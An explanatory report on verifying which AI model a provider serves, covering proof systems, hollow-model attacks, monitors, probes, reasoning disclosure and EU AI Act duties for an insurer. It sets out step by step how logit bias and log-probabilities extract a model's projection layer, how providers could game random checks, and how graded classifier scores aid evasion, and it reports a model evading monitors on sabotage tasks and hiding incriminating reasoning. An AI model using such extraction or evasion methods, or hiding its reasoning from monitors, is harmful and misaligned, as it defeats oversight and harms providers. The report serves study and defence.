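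zkLLM, an influential system from 2024, produces proofs for models with up to 13 billion parameters in less than 15 minutes each. Song gives the time for the 13-billion-parameter model as 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100 chip, and Jin and colleagues describe this as the cost of generating a single token. One such proof for each of the insurer's million monthly requests would keep about 310 chips busy full time, and the insurer's requests use thousands of tokens each.

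Wang's NanoZK proves each layer separately and uses a chain of hashes to show that the output of one layer is the input of the next. Many machines can therefore work in parallel, and the proofs for 12 layers total only 83 kilobytes. But the largest complete layers Wang measured were a sixth as wide as those in the smallest GPT-2. Wang projects that proving that model's layers would take about 14 minutes in sequence, or two minutes on 12 graphics chips. The system is meant for audits and high-stakes decisions that can wait a few minutes. The insurer's drafts could probably wait too, because they go to a human handler. But Wang's projections are for a model from 2019, and the insurer uses a newer one.

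According to Song, a 2026 system called FlashProve handles a model with 400 billion parameters, the largest in this line of work and much closer in size to commercial models. Per chip, proving takes about 72 times as long as an efficient service takes to read the same text.

These systems also prove a slightly different calculation from the one providers run. Commercial services use floating-point numbers, which round differently depending on the chip and the batch, while the proofs use integers. In another system that Song describes, the integer version chose the same next token as the floating-point model only about 85 percent of the time. A provider would therefore have to serve the integer version or be unable to prove some of its honest answers. Failed proofs are also a problem for secrecy, because they depend on the model's hidden activations, and a customer who sent enough requests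 could learn something about those activations from the pattern.

### Hollow models

A valid proof also doesn't establish that the provider answers customers with the model it declared. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, July 2026) showed that a provider can declare a large model, commit to weights that make much of it redundant, and serve customers from a much smaller model that gives identical answers. If a customer asks for a proof, the provider can produce a genuine one for the large model, because that model's computation satisfies every equation the proof requires.

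Gong and colleagues stress that this is not a flaw in the proof systems. The proof ties the answer to the committed weights, as intended, but does not show how much computation the provider did or whether every declared parameter contributes. The attack applies where the architecture is public and the weights are secret. If the weights are public, or the customer has a trusted reference for them, the customer can see what they contain. Some companies have misunderstood what these proofs show. For example, a glossary from Ledger, which makes cryptocurrency wallets, says they confirm details like a model's size.

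The insurer chose its model for how well it drafts claims, so a hollow model is less of a risk to it than to a buyer who pays by parameter count. If the insurer tested the model under one commitment and receives proofs against the same commitment, the model that passed its tests is still the one producing the answers, however small it really is. A regulator that set rules by model size could not rely on these proofs in the same way.

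### Checking random parts of the computation

Song's system, published in November 2026, tries to avoid both the full cost of a proof and the switch to integers. It works as follows:

1. The provider publishes its identifier, along with a one-time proof that the committed data is well formed.
2. It serves requests with its normal software, which also records the inputs and outputs of each major operation.
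3. When an answer is complete, the provider commits to the recording.
4. A hash of the commitment, the request and the answer selects random blocks of the computation, with expensive blocks more likely to be chosen. It also selects some of the steps at which the model picked a token.
5. The provider proves in zero knowledge that each selected block gives the recorded output, within the rounding error that honest chips can produce, and that each selected token follows the committed sampling rule.

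Rounding tolerances are sensitive to software settings. Song found no false rejections in about 1.85 million blocks from five models. In earlier tests, though, a default setting in the widely used software PyTorch put three quarters of the results of some operations outside the limits, by a factor of up to 31, so an honest provider using the default would have failed. Changing that setting and the precision of the final scores reduced throughput by 1 to 3 percent.

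To see how well random checks work, suppose a share $\sigma$ of the computation, measured by cost, is wrong. One random check misses the wrong part with probability $1-\sigma$, and $k$ independent checks all miss it with probability $(1-\sigma)^k$. The probability of detection is therefore

$$1-(1-\sigma)^k.$$

If half the computation is wrong, ten checks detect it 99.9 percent of the time. If a tenth is wrong, ten checks detect it only 65 percent of the time, and reaching 99 percent takes 44 checks.

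This would be enough if the provider had only one try, but it can work out which blocks the hash selects before it sends anything. If the selection includes an incorrect block, the provider can change a random number in its commitment and hash again. If half the blocks are incorrect and the hash selects ten, about one attempt in 1,024 selects only correct blocks, and a computer would find one almost instantly.

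If the provider makes $Q$ attempts, its chance of at least one success is no more than $Q(1-\sigma)^k$. To keep that below a target $\varepsilon$, the number of checks must satisfy

$$k \ge \frac{\ln(Q/\varepsilon)}{-\ln(1-\sigma)}.$$

Song allows for $2^{64}$ attempts over the life of the service and wants the total chance of a successful deception to stay below $2^{-40}$. Half of that limit, $2^{-41}$, covers the chance that sampling misses a deception. With $\sigma = 0.5$, each check halves the provider's chance of escaping detection, so Song needs $k = 64 + 41 = 105$ checks.

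The system makes 315 checks, 105 in each of three pools, which cover reading the input, generating the answer and choosing the tokens. A single pool would be easy to exploit. Generating a 500-token draft from a 10,000-token claim file takes only about 5 percent of the total computation, so a provider could write every draft with a cheap model and leave the other 95 percent correct. Lowering the threshold from half to a tenth would require 2,073 checks and make proving take about 6.6 times as much computation.

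The customer can reduce the number of checks by supplying the randomness. If the customer stores the provider's commitment before sending an unpredictable number to select the blocks, the provider can't keep changing its commitment until it gets a favorable selection. Song uses 153 checks in this mode, with a less demanding security target.

### Results and tolerated cheating

Song produced proofs of complete answers from two small open models:

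| Model | Random checks | Time to produce the proof | Proof size | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, first version of the system | 315 | 3,878 seconds | 150 MB | 12.0 seconds |
| Qwen3-0.6B, newer version | 153 | 570 seconds | 8 MB | 10.8 seconds |
| Qwen3-4B, newer version | 6 | 273 seconds | 8 MB | 7.2 seconds |

The newer version ran on a more powerful chip and made fewer checks, so the improvement isn't all due to better methods. The six checks on the 4-billion-parameter model were a development test and far too few for security. Song also ran one component on a 30-billion-parameter model, but that test revealed some of the weights and did not link the computation to the answer a user received.

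In the newer version, a proof for the 0.6-billion-parameter model took about 103 times as long as the answer itself. Song therefore suggests proving no more than 1 percent of answers, which would still roughly double the provider's computing. This could be worthwhile for the insurer. The provider would have to commit to every answer before it knew which ones the insurer would select for proof. If it used a cheaper model for 500 of the million monthly requests, the chance that a 1 percent audit missed all of them would be $0.99^{500} \approx 0.7$ percent. Statistical tests of the answers are very unlikely to detect substitution that rare.

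Common ways of saving money exceed the threshold of one half because they affect most of the computation. In Song's tests on the 0.6-billion-parameter model, quantizing to 4 or 8 bits put 68 percent of the computation outside the tolerance, and substituting another model put at least 82 percent outside it.

Song offers no guarantee against cheating below the threshold and treats it as tolerated. The checks would still catch much of it. By the detection formula, if a tenth of one pool were wrong, a single attempt would have about a 1 in 64,000 chance of passing 105 checks. But a provider that generates its own randomness could make 64,000 attempts very quickly, so it could probably find one that passes.

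A provider could also cheat on long documents, because models give very little weight to most of a long text. It could skip the least important parts and stay within the rounding tolerance. Song estimates that an ideal cheater could save 6 to 8 percent of the computation at about 4,000 tokens and as much as 37 percent at about 33,000, a length that a claim with years of medical notes could easily reach. Song also describes a way to skip most of the work of reading a prompt while leaving only about 4 percent of the computation formally wrong. Song leaves this method out of scope because it exists only to fool this kind of proof and its effect on the answers is unknown.

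The guarantee also doesn't cover small acts of sabotage. The scheme is designed to catch a provider that cuts costs, and changing one word doesn't save money. Suppose an answer has 3,000 reasoning tokens and 300 visible ones, and the provider changes one token so that "pay" becomes "refuse". The 105 token checks would include that token about 3 percent of the time.

### Fingerprints and checks on the provider's side

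Other methods reduce the computation needed by giving the verifier more access or by again relying partly on trust in hardware. TOPLOC records a compact fingerprint of the model's last activations, which takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 27 kilobytes for a 3,300-token answer. A verifier runs the same text through its own copy of the model in a single pass and compares the results. The TOPLOC paper reports that the method can detect a change of model, prompt or precision while tolerating ordinary numerical differences.

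To check the fingerprints, the verifier needs the model's weights and the full text, including any hidden prompt and reasoning. This method suits a company that rents out computing power for open models. For a closed model, only the provider or an auditor with the weights could check the fingerprints, although the insurer could store them and hand them over in a dispute.

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for a powerful verifier. The provider commits to the activations and later reveals values at points the customer chooses, with short proofs that they match the commitment. For a LLaMA2 model, this added 0.97 percent to the time the provider needs for an answer, and the customer's check took 0.12 percent of that time. The overhead is low because the guarantee is weaker. The proofs show that the provider has not altered the recorded values since committing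 to them, but Baser and colleagues note that they don't establish where those values came from. The design also assumes that a trusted party publishes the model, so it doesn't suit a closed one.

Jin and colleagues' system, AFTUNE, fits the insurer's situation better. The provider runs the model on its usual chips, records the activations at the boundaries between groups of layers, and sends the customer hashes of those activations. The customer can later pick a group of layers to check. A protected environment on the provider's side loads just those layers, recomputes their output from the recorded input, and compares it with the recorded output. The environment sends the customer only whether the two match, so the weights never leave the provider.

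This arrangement avoids running a huge model inside protected hardware. The checks need only an ordinary processor with a protected environment, which the major cloud platforms already offer. The arrangement has the same weakness to physical attacks as full attestation, and detection also depends on chance. If a provider falsified one group of layers out of ten in every answer, and the insurer checked one random group in each of 30 answers, the insurer would have about a 96 percent chance of catching the provider ($1 - 0.9^{30}$). A provider that swapped the whole model would probably fail the first check.

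### Proof of computation and proof of safety

These methods all check which computation ran. A backdoored model passes every one of them if the provider serves it faithfully, and Song explicitly leaves backdoors out of scope. Song also cites recent work in which a poisoned model turns harmless rounding differences between systems into different answers. A proof that tolerates ordinary rounding differences must also tolerate the ones such a model exploits.

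This limit matters more when the configuration is hidden, as it is in Song's scheme. A provider could commit from the start to instructions that weaken certain answers, and the proof would confirm that it had applied them correctly. The proof also would not cover output from other models, such as safety classifiers or models that summarize hidden reasoning, unless the provider committed to those separately. If the assistant cites a policy exclusion that doesn't exist, the proof shows only that the committed model produced that answer.

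Such proofs would still strengthen the insurer's other evidence. If the insurer could demand a proof for any answer, a dishonest provider would risk being caught by reserving a better model for tests, so the insurer's 3,000 clean trials would be a more reliable guide to next month's drafts. The model might still recognise a test and behave differently.

### Who can adopt these defenses

The insurer cannot set up any of this alone. The survey by Zhou and colleagues covers ten cryptographic and hardware mechanisms that protect customers against the provider: confidential computing on H100 chips, zkLLM, and eight protocols for private inference. All ten need the provider's cooperation.

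Those eight protocols let a model process a customer's input without the provider seeing it, which would be attractive for medical notes, but they are not designed to prove which model ran. They are also extremely slow. Only two have run on a model with at least 7 billion parameters, and one of those, PUMA, takes about five minutes per token, or about 25 hours for a 300-token draft.

Twenty of the 50 defenses in the survey treat the provider as the adversary, and customers can deploy six of them without the provider's help. One statistically compares the provider's answers with those of a reference model. The other five change what the customer sends, such as by replacing sensitive words or keeping the private parts of a task on a local model. The insurer could use one of these five to remove patients' names from claims. According to Zhou and colleagues, these methods hide explicit identifiers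 better than they hide meaning, so a description of a very rare disease might still reveal who the patient is.

For everything else, the insurer has to persuade the provider to cooperate. A commitment is probably the easiest thing to ask for, since it reveals no weights and takes little computation. Song needed 94 seconds to commit to a model with 596 million parameters on a single consumer graphics chip. Without a proof, the commitment would not show which weights were used on a given claim. But if the contract gave an agreed auditor access to the provider's servers, the auditor could check the weights loaded there against the published commitment.

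## Which internal signals providers could share, and the risks

An insurer can use a commitment to identify the model, but not to learn how the model handled a particular claim. To learn that, it would need the provider to share internal signals, meaning information from inside the model or its serving system that is not in the response text. The table lists seven, from least to most revealing.

| Signal | How it arises | Decision it would improve | Offered in December 2026 | How it could mislead |
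|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration identifiers and change notices | The serving software labels its current setup | When to rerun tests | Model names and retirement dates. OpenAI has deprecated its finer identifier | Something the label doesn't cover may change |
| Safety-classifier scores | A separate system rates the request or answer | Which claims to reword or reroute | Google's safety ratings, OpenAI's moderation scores, Anthropic's refusal categories | A high score may reflect the subject and not any harm |
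| Log-probabilities | The model's last layer scores every possible token | Which drafts need a senior handler | Up to 20 per position from OpenAI, but none when a GPT-6 model reasons | Confidence in a word is not the chance that the draft is right |
| Reasoning summaries | A model condenses the hidden reasoning | Where a handler should look first | OpenAI and Anthropic, on request | The summary may omit the step that mattered |
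| Full hidden reasoning | The model writes it before answering | How to fix a recurring fault | OpenAI and Anthropic withhold it | It may omit what drove the answer |
| Probe scores | A small classifier reads the activations | Which drafts to check | No field in OpenAI's or Anthropic's documented responses | Error rates may differ on medical claims |
| Activations | Each layer computes them for each token | How to build a probe for the insurer's own faults | No field in OpenAI's or Anthropic's documented responses | Few customers could interpret them |

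### Identifiers and classifier scores

If the provider shared an identifier that changed with every update, the insurer would know when to rerun its tests. OpenAI used to offer something close to this, the field `system_fingerprint`, which represents the configuration the model runs on, according to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*. Customers could combine it with a fixed random seed to notice changes. OpenAI now lists both the fingerprint and the seed as deprecated.

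OpenAI also gives customers less to pin with its newest models. The same reference lists a version of GPT-5.5 dated April 23, 2026, but no dated version of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists that model's default snapshot as `gpt-6-astra`. OpenAI may well keep that snapshot fixed, but a customer can't tell from the name. The company does announce retirement dates, such as December 11, 2026 for o3. These notices help the insurer plan a migration, but they don't cover a new classifier or a change in the serving software.

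A competitor would learn very little from an identifier, so providers have little reason to withhold one. The main drawback is false alarms, because a single identifier would also change after a harmless hardware update. With separate identifiers for the weights, added instructions, classifiers and serving software, the insurer could decide which tests to repeat.

A classifier score would show how close ordinary claims come to a refusal. If claims about one infection regularly scored just below the threshold, the insurer could send them to another model before any were refused. OpenAI's API can run a moderation model on request and return a score for each category. But the customer chooses that model, so its scores don't show how close a claim came to OpenAI's own biology block. Anthropic's refusals include a category and a short explanation, and Anthropic warns that the explanation's wording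 can change.

Exact scores would also help people evade the classifier. Someone rewording a dangerous request learns little from a series of identical refusals. But if the score falls from 0.93 to 0.91, they know the last change helped and can build on it.

### Log-probabilities and model theft

Log-probabilities would let the insurer send a draft to a senior handler whenever the model gave "pay" a probability of only 0.55, against 0.45 for "refuse". They would also make monitoring the model for drift much cheaper. But a model that reasons first may settle on a recommendation before it writes any visible text. It could then give "pay" a probability of 0.99, even if it would have reached the opposite conclusion on a second run.

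OpenAI's API returns log-probabilities for at most 20 alternatives per token. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove the log-probability settings whenever a GPT-6 model reasons. Reasoning can't be turned off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so neither offers log-probabilities. Support on older models has been inconsistent. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, customers reported server errors when they asked GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4 for two or more alternatives.

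Providers have a security reason to limit this signal. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used it to extract weights from commercial models. Their attack targets the last step of the computation, in which the model multiplies its final activations $h$ by a matrix $W$, the projection layer:

$$z = Wh.$$

The result $z$ contains the logits, the scores that the model converts into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A Llama model with 7 billion parameters has 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary but only 4,096 final activations, so its logits can vary in only 4,096 independent directions, whatever the prompt. In a tiny model with three tokens and two activations, every set of logits would lie on one flat plane, and two readings in different directions would be enough to locate that plane.

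The attack works as follows on an API that returns the five most likely tokens:

1. The attacker sends a prompt and notes the model's favorite next token, $R$.
2. It uses logit bias, a setting that adds a chosen number $B$ to a token's logit, to push four other tokens into the top five alongside $R$.
3. It computes each of these tokens' logits relative to $R$. If $y_i$ and $y_R$ are the returned log-probabilities, then
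$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B.$$
4. It repeats this for the whole vocabulary, and then for more prompts than the model has final activations.
5. It uses singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the independent directions in a table of numbers. The number of directions is the model's width, and the directions themselves reveal the projection layer.

Carlini and colleagues extracted the projection layers of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for about $4 and $12. They found widths of 1,024 and 2,048, which OpenAI confirmed. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they measured the width for $200 and $800 and estimated that extracting the full layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI asked them not to publish those widths. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's width at about 4,096.

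The attack recovered $WG$, where $G$ is an unknown square matrix, so it determined the projection layer only up to a linear transformation. It revealed nothing directly about the earlier layers, where most of the computation happens, and did not produce a working copy of any model. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the projection layer has about 131 million weights, or 2 percent of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers and no immediate practical consequences of knowing this one.

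Google and OpenAI nevertheless changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defense the paper suggests is to forbid requests that combine logit bias with log-probabilities, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. The insurer could still get log-probabilities, since it doesn't need logit bias.

Removing log-probabilities doesn't fully solve the problem, because an attacker can still learn about the logits by changing the bias and seeing which token the model outputs. Until recently, such attacks recovered only the differences between logits. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, recovered the original values by exploiting rounding. Computers round larger numbers more coarsely, so two biased logits that should differ slightly can round to the same value. Whether they do depends on the logits' original size.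 Under the paper's assumptions about the arithmetic, finding two tokens and recovering their logits takes at most 52 queries. The method succeeded on all 128 test inputs in each of three open serving programs. Chen and Gong also extracted a small model's complete output layer, again up to a linear transformation. Providers could subtract the largest logit from all the others before adding the bias, which stopped the new leak in their tests.

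A provider could instead share the order of the most likely tokens without their probabilities. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) reports that long rankings served as a signature of the projection layer. Each layer can produce only a tiny share of all possible rankings, and even one small training step changed which rankings a layer could produce. Building a different layer that allows the same rankings is computationally intractable in the worst case. An auditor with the weights could therefore check whether they could have produced a given ranking.

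The rankings would have to be much longer than today's 20 tokens, since distinguishing two versions of the 8-billion-parameter model Olmo 3 took 2,481. But full rankings let an attacker approximate the projection layer, so the provider would have to choose a length in between. The signature also covers only that layer, so a provider could in principle attach the genuine layer to a cheaper model.

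Log-probabilities can also reveal private information about the input. *What do your logits know?* (2026) simulated APIs that return the top 20 values and often predicted, better than chance, details of the input that the query had not asked about. A log with the medical notes removed might still reveal information about the patient, so the insurer should protect it accordingly.

### Why providers hide reasoning

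Hidden reasoning would probably be the easiest signal for the insurer's staff to use. When a draft cites an exclusion that isn't in the policy, the reasoning might show whether the error came from a misread clause, a statement in the claimant's letter, or a guess, each of which needs a different fix.

OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says the company shows reasoning only as a summary "for safety". OpenAI's guide to its open-weight models, *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, says developers should not show raw reasoning to end users because it may contain harmful material or reveal the developer's instructions. These risks are a good reason to keep raw reasoning from claimants, but a weaker reason to keep it from the insurer, which wrote most of those instructions.

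Copying is a more serious concern, because a rival could train its own model on the reasoning. Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects, assumes that reasoning is disproportionately effective for this. He hypothesizes that reasoning models have a deep tendency to reveal their reasoning, and that fully suppressing this tendency would make them much less intelligent. He also complains that Anthropic has published too little about such copying for outsiders to judge its claims.

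Anthropic's API refuses requests for the raw reasoning text under the category "reasoning_extraction". According to Anthropic, the usual cause is a prompt that asks the model to put its reasoning in the answer, such as in a scratchpad section or a JSON field named `reasoning`. The request can also be in a tool description. The insurer could easily trigger this refusal by accident if its draft template had such a field for handlers to read.

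Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category and charges for refusals, even those that come before any output. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, 10,000 refused claims of 10,000 tokens each would cost $1,000 and produce no drafts. Anthropic suggests asking for a short explanation, the evidence behind a result, or a summary of actions. The insurer would do best to ask for the policy clause behind each recommendation, because a handler can check a clause without knowing how the model reached its conclusion.

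Customers can also request a summary of the reasoning, though OpenAI may first require them to verify their organisation. A summary can help locate the part of a claim that caused trouble. But if the model briefly doubted a diagnosis code somewhere in 3,000 tokens of reasoning, a 200-token summary could easily omit that. The insurer couldn't tell whether the model never doubted the code or the summary left the doubt out. An empty summary may be uninformative too. In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, JD42 reported that one of OpenAI's summary settings had stopped returning any text.

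### What hidden reasoning is worth

Full reasoning can also omit what influenced an answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. An insurer reading similar reasoning could miss the influence of a claimant's letter in most cases.

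Even incomplete reasoning can expose a bad plan, particularly on hard tasks where a model has to work through many steps in writing. A 2025 paper with several OpenAI co-authors called reading a model's reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to watch agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes monitoring everything that Astra and similar models do inside the company, including their reasoning.

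*OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that a system monitoring OpenAI's coding agents examined tens of millions of task records in five months. About 1,000 conversations raised a moderate alert, many of them from deliberate tests, and none raised the most severe kind. Monitoring is therefore practical at a much larger scale than the insurer's, but alert counts don't measure how many problems the monitor missed.

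The 2026 evidence on whether models can hide things from a monitor that reads their reasoning is mixed. OpenAI's CoT-Control study found that reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote in their reasoning. But the UK's AISI found that newer models were better at leaving out specified content when told to. GPT-6 Astra's system card reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could use its reasoning, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. According to *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the card, Astra can avoid incriminating itself in its reasoning and can evade internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

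The cause is disputed. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, which leaves part of the reasoning outside natural language. The commentary says OpenAI attributes the decrease mostly or entirely to other factors, but it doubts that explanation. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused" but didn't deny that Astra uses the method. According to the newsletter Transformer, OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak said this kind of monitoring has "no good substitute now". *Astra Is Hard To Monitor* predicts that such monitoring will probably never be easier than it is today.

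Reasoning that reveals a fault is therefore useful evidence for the insurer, but reasoning that shows no fault is only mildly reassuring. Sharing reasoning widely could also make it less informative. A provider that expected customers to read it would be tempted to train the model to make it more presentable, and the model might learn to leave out the information a monitor needs.

### Activation probes

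A probe avoids relying on what the model writes. To build one, researchers collect examples with and without some property, such as deception, and record the model's activations on each. They then train a small classifier to separate the two groups. A common choice is a weighted sum of the activations $a$, converted into a score between 0 and 1:

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot a + b)}}.$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Running the probe takes little extra compute, because the model computes the activations anyway. But only someone with access to the activations can run it, and an update to the model can make it inaccurate.

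Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, tested this on the open model Llama 3.3 70B. When they set the threshold to flag 1 percent of ordinary chat answers, the probe caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers in their test sets. They still judged its performance insufficient for a robust defense.

Suppose the insurer had an equally accurate probe for bad drafts, and one draft in a thousand was bad. Each month it would correctly flag 950 of the 1,000 bad drafts and wrongly flag 9,990 good ones, so about 9 percent of its flags would be right. The flags would still help the insurer decide what to check first, because a flagged draft would be 87 times as likely to be bad as an average one. But if medical language raised the false-alarm rate to 5 percent, the probe would wrongly flag nearly 50,000 good drafts, and fewer than 2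 percent of its flags would be right.

This is why a probe score needs calibration on the insurer's own traffic. If the score is calibrated, about 80 percent of drafts that score 0.8 are bad. The insurer can't assume this from a test on other companies' chats, so it would have to grade drafts across the whole range of scores and measure the share of bad ones in each band. A random sample of 3,000 drafts would contain only about three bad ones, so the insurer should grade extra drafts with high scores and add some with known faults. It would have to repeat this after each model update.

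A probe also detects only what its training examples represent. An invented exclusion may be an honest mistake, which a deception probe isn't trained to flag. A low score doesn't prove honesty either, since Daniels and colleagues found a system prompt that misled the auditor by changing a model's activations.

With the raw activations, the insurer could train a probe on its own faults, but this would involve a lot of data. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers, each with 4,096 activations per token. At two bytes per activation, one answer with 3,300 output tokens would produce about 865 megabytes, and a million such answers would produce about 865 terabytes. A commercial model would probably produce far more.

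Activations would also be the most useful signal to a rival. Anyone with both the final activations and the logits could solve for the projection layer directly, and activations from earlier layers could help train an imitation of the rest of the model. AuditBench gives providers little reason to accept that risk for ordinary customers, since its investigator did no better with activations than with the best input-output tools.

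### Sharing less than everything

Providers could reduce these risks by sharing less detail. A score with three decimal places has about 1,000 possible values and can give an attacker up to 10 bits of information per request, while a score with three bands (low, medium and high) gives at most 1.6 bits. The insurer would lose little, because it mainly needs to know which drafts to check. A persistent attacker could still learn from many requests, so the provider would also have to watch for long series of near-identical prompts.

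OpenAI's misalignment alerts are already a coarse signal of this kind. OpenAI warns that its monitoring can miss problems or flag legitimate activity.

Delaying a signal makes it less useful to attackers, who need feedback after each attempt. If the insurer received last week's scores every Monday, it could still notice that one type of claim was causing problems. But the scores would arrive too late to stop a bad draft the day it was written, so the insurer would still need its own payment controls.

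Vetting customers would help against copying because a health insurer, unlike an anonymous account, has a known address and a contract it doesn't want to lose. A rival could still use stolen credentials or a respectable customer as cover, so volume limits matter too. If the insurer could read the full reasoning for 500 drafts a month, it would see about 1.5 million of its three billion reasoning tokens, or 0.05 percent. That should be enough to investigate recurring faults, but a rival would need a great many such accounts to collect a large training set.

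The provider could also run a check itself and return only the result. After finding a bad draft, the insurer would send the draft's identifier and ask whether the reasoning mentioned the missing exclusion. The weights, reasoning and activations would stay with the provider, which would also reduce the privacy risk from extra copies.

The insurer would have to trust the provider's answer, but it may already receive encrypted copies of the model's raw reasoning, which could make cheating harder. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) explains that two providers' APIs send these copies to customers. If the insurer stored them, the provider could decrypt a disputed one for an auditor both sides accept. The provider could not then substitute more favorable reasoning, as long as each copy could decrypt to only one text.

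None of these remedies prevents false confidence. Suppose handlers catch 80 percent of the 1,000 bad drafts each month and miss 200. The provider then adds a probe that flags 600 of the 1,000. Handlers catch 95 percent of the flagged drafts, but they relax when they see "low risk" and catch only 40 percent of the other 400. They now miss 30 flagged drafts and 240 unflagged ones, for a total of 270, up from 200 without the probe. The insurer could avoid this by hiding low scores from handlers and using high scores only to order a second review.

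## What the law requires and whether it should require more

Providers decide which internal signals to share unless a contract or law requires them to share more. The European Union's AI Act has rules on what a model provider owes companies that build on its model.

### The insurer's position under EU law

Suppose the insurer operates in the EU. It then has two roles under the definitions in *Article 3* of the European Commission's online edition of the Act. It is a "downstream provider" because it built the claims assistant, an AI system that integrates a model. This is true even if it built the assistant only for its own use. It is also a "deployer" because it uses the assistant under its own authority. If it had bought a finished assistant from a software company, it would only be a deployer.

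Model providers owe documentation to downstream providers but not to mere deployers. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the provider of a general-purpose model to write this documentation and keep it up to date. The documentation must give downstream providers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. This requirement does not override trade secret protection.

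The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of the provider's documentation, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, architecture and number of parameters, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of the training data. It does not require error rates, a description of safety classifiers, notice of updates, or a way to check which model answered a request. The provider must give its evaluation results to the authorities if they ask, but the annex does not entitle the insurer to see them.

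The insurer could argue that the broader phrase about limitations fills some of these gaps. A safeguard that weakens answers on certain topics without the customer's knowledge, like the one Anthropic briefly planned for Fable 5, limits what the customer gets. But Article 53 refers to the limitations of the model, and a provider could reply that the safeguard is part of the service around the model.

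Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Its Model Documentation Form sets out which items go to the authorities and which to downstream providers. Signatories also agree to answer downstream providers' requests for further necessary information, normally within 14 days. The form has a field for evidence that a model is authentic, but for a model offered as a service, the example it gives is the endpoint's address. The address identifies a server, and the provider can change the model's weights without changing the address.

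### High-risk systems

The Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, but the claims assistant probably isn't one. In insurance, the high-risk list covers systems that assess risks or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance, such as a private insurer's premium calculator. It also covers systems that decide on public benefits, including healthcare, for a public authority, so a claims assistant might be high-risk if the insurer runs part of a public scheme.

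If the insurer built such a calculator on a closed model, the European Commission's *Article 25* would require a written agreement between the insurer and the model's provider. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the insurer needs to comply with the Act. A separate paragraph applies when a company turns someone else's finished AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider then has to disclose known limitations and failure modes and give targeted technical access for testing, unless it clearly stated in advance that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

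None of this applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules because standards and national authorities were not ready. It also made breaches of these two paragraphs of Article 25 punishable by fines.

| Rule | Who owes what | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Article 53 and Annex XII | Model providers give documentation to downstream providers | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2, 2026 |
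| Article 25(4) | Model suppliers and providers of high-risk systems agree in writing on information, access and help | December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as insurance pricing, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Article 13 | Providers of high-risk systems give deployers instructions, including expected accuracy and planned changes | Same dates |
| Article 26 | Deployers monitor high-risk systems, report serious incidents and keep logs for at least six months | Same dates |

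The last two rules depend on information from further up the supply chain. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, a company that sold the premium calculator to other insurers would have to state how accurate it is and what could reduce its accuracy. The company could measure accuracy itself, but it might not know that the model was about to change. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep only the logs "under their control", which excludes the model provider's serving logs.

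*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) recommends limiting the duty in Article 25(4) to suppliers that have a direct contract with the company building the high-risk system. The paper was published by CERRE, a Brussels think tank, with support from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Under its proposal, an insurer that reached its model through a cloud platform would ask the platform for information, and the platform would ask the model provider. This is practical, because a supplier may not know that its product is part of a high-risk system. But Article 25(4) mentions only the agreement with the company that builds the system, so the platform's power to get an answer would depend on its own contract with the model provider.

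### Enforcement and liability

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), the office can demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

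The office is small for this job. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit has 36 staff. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

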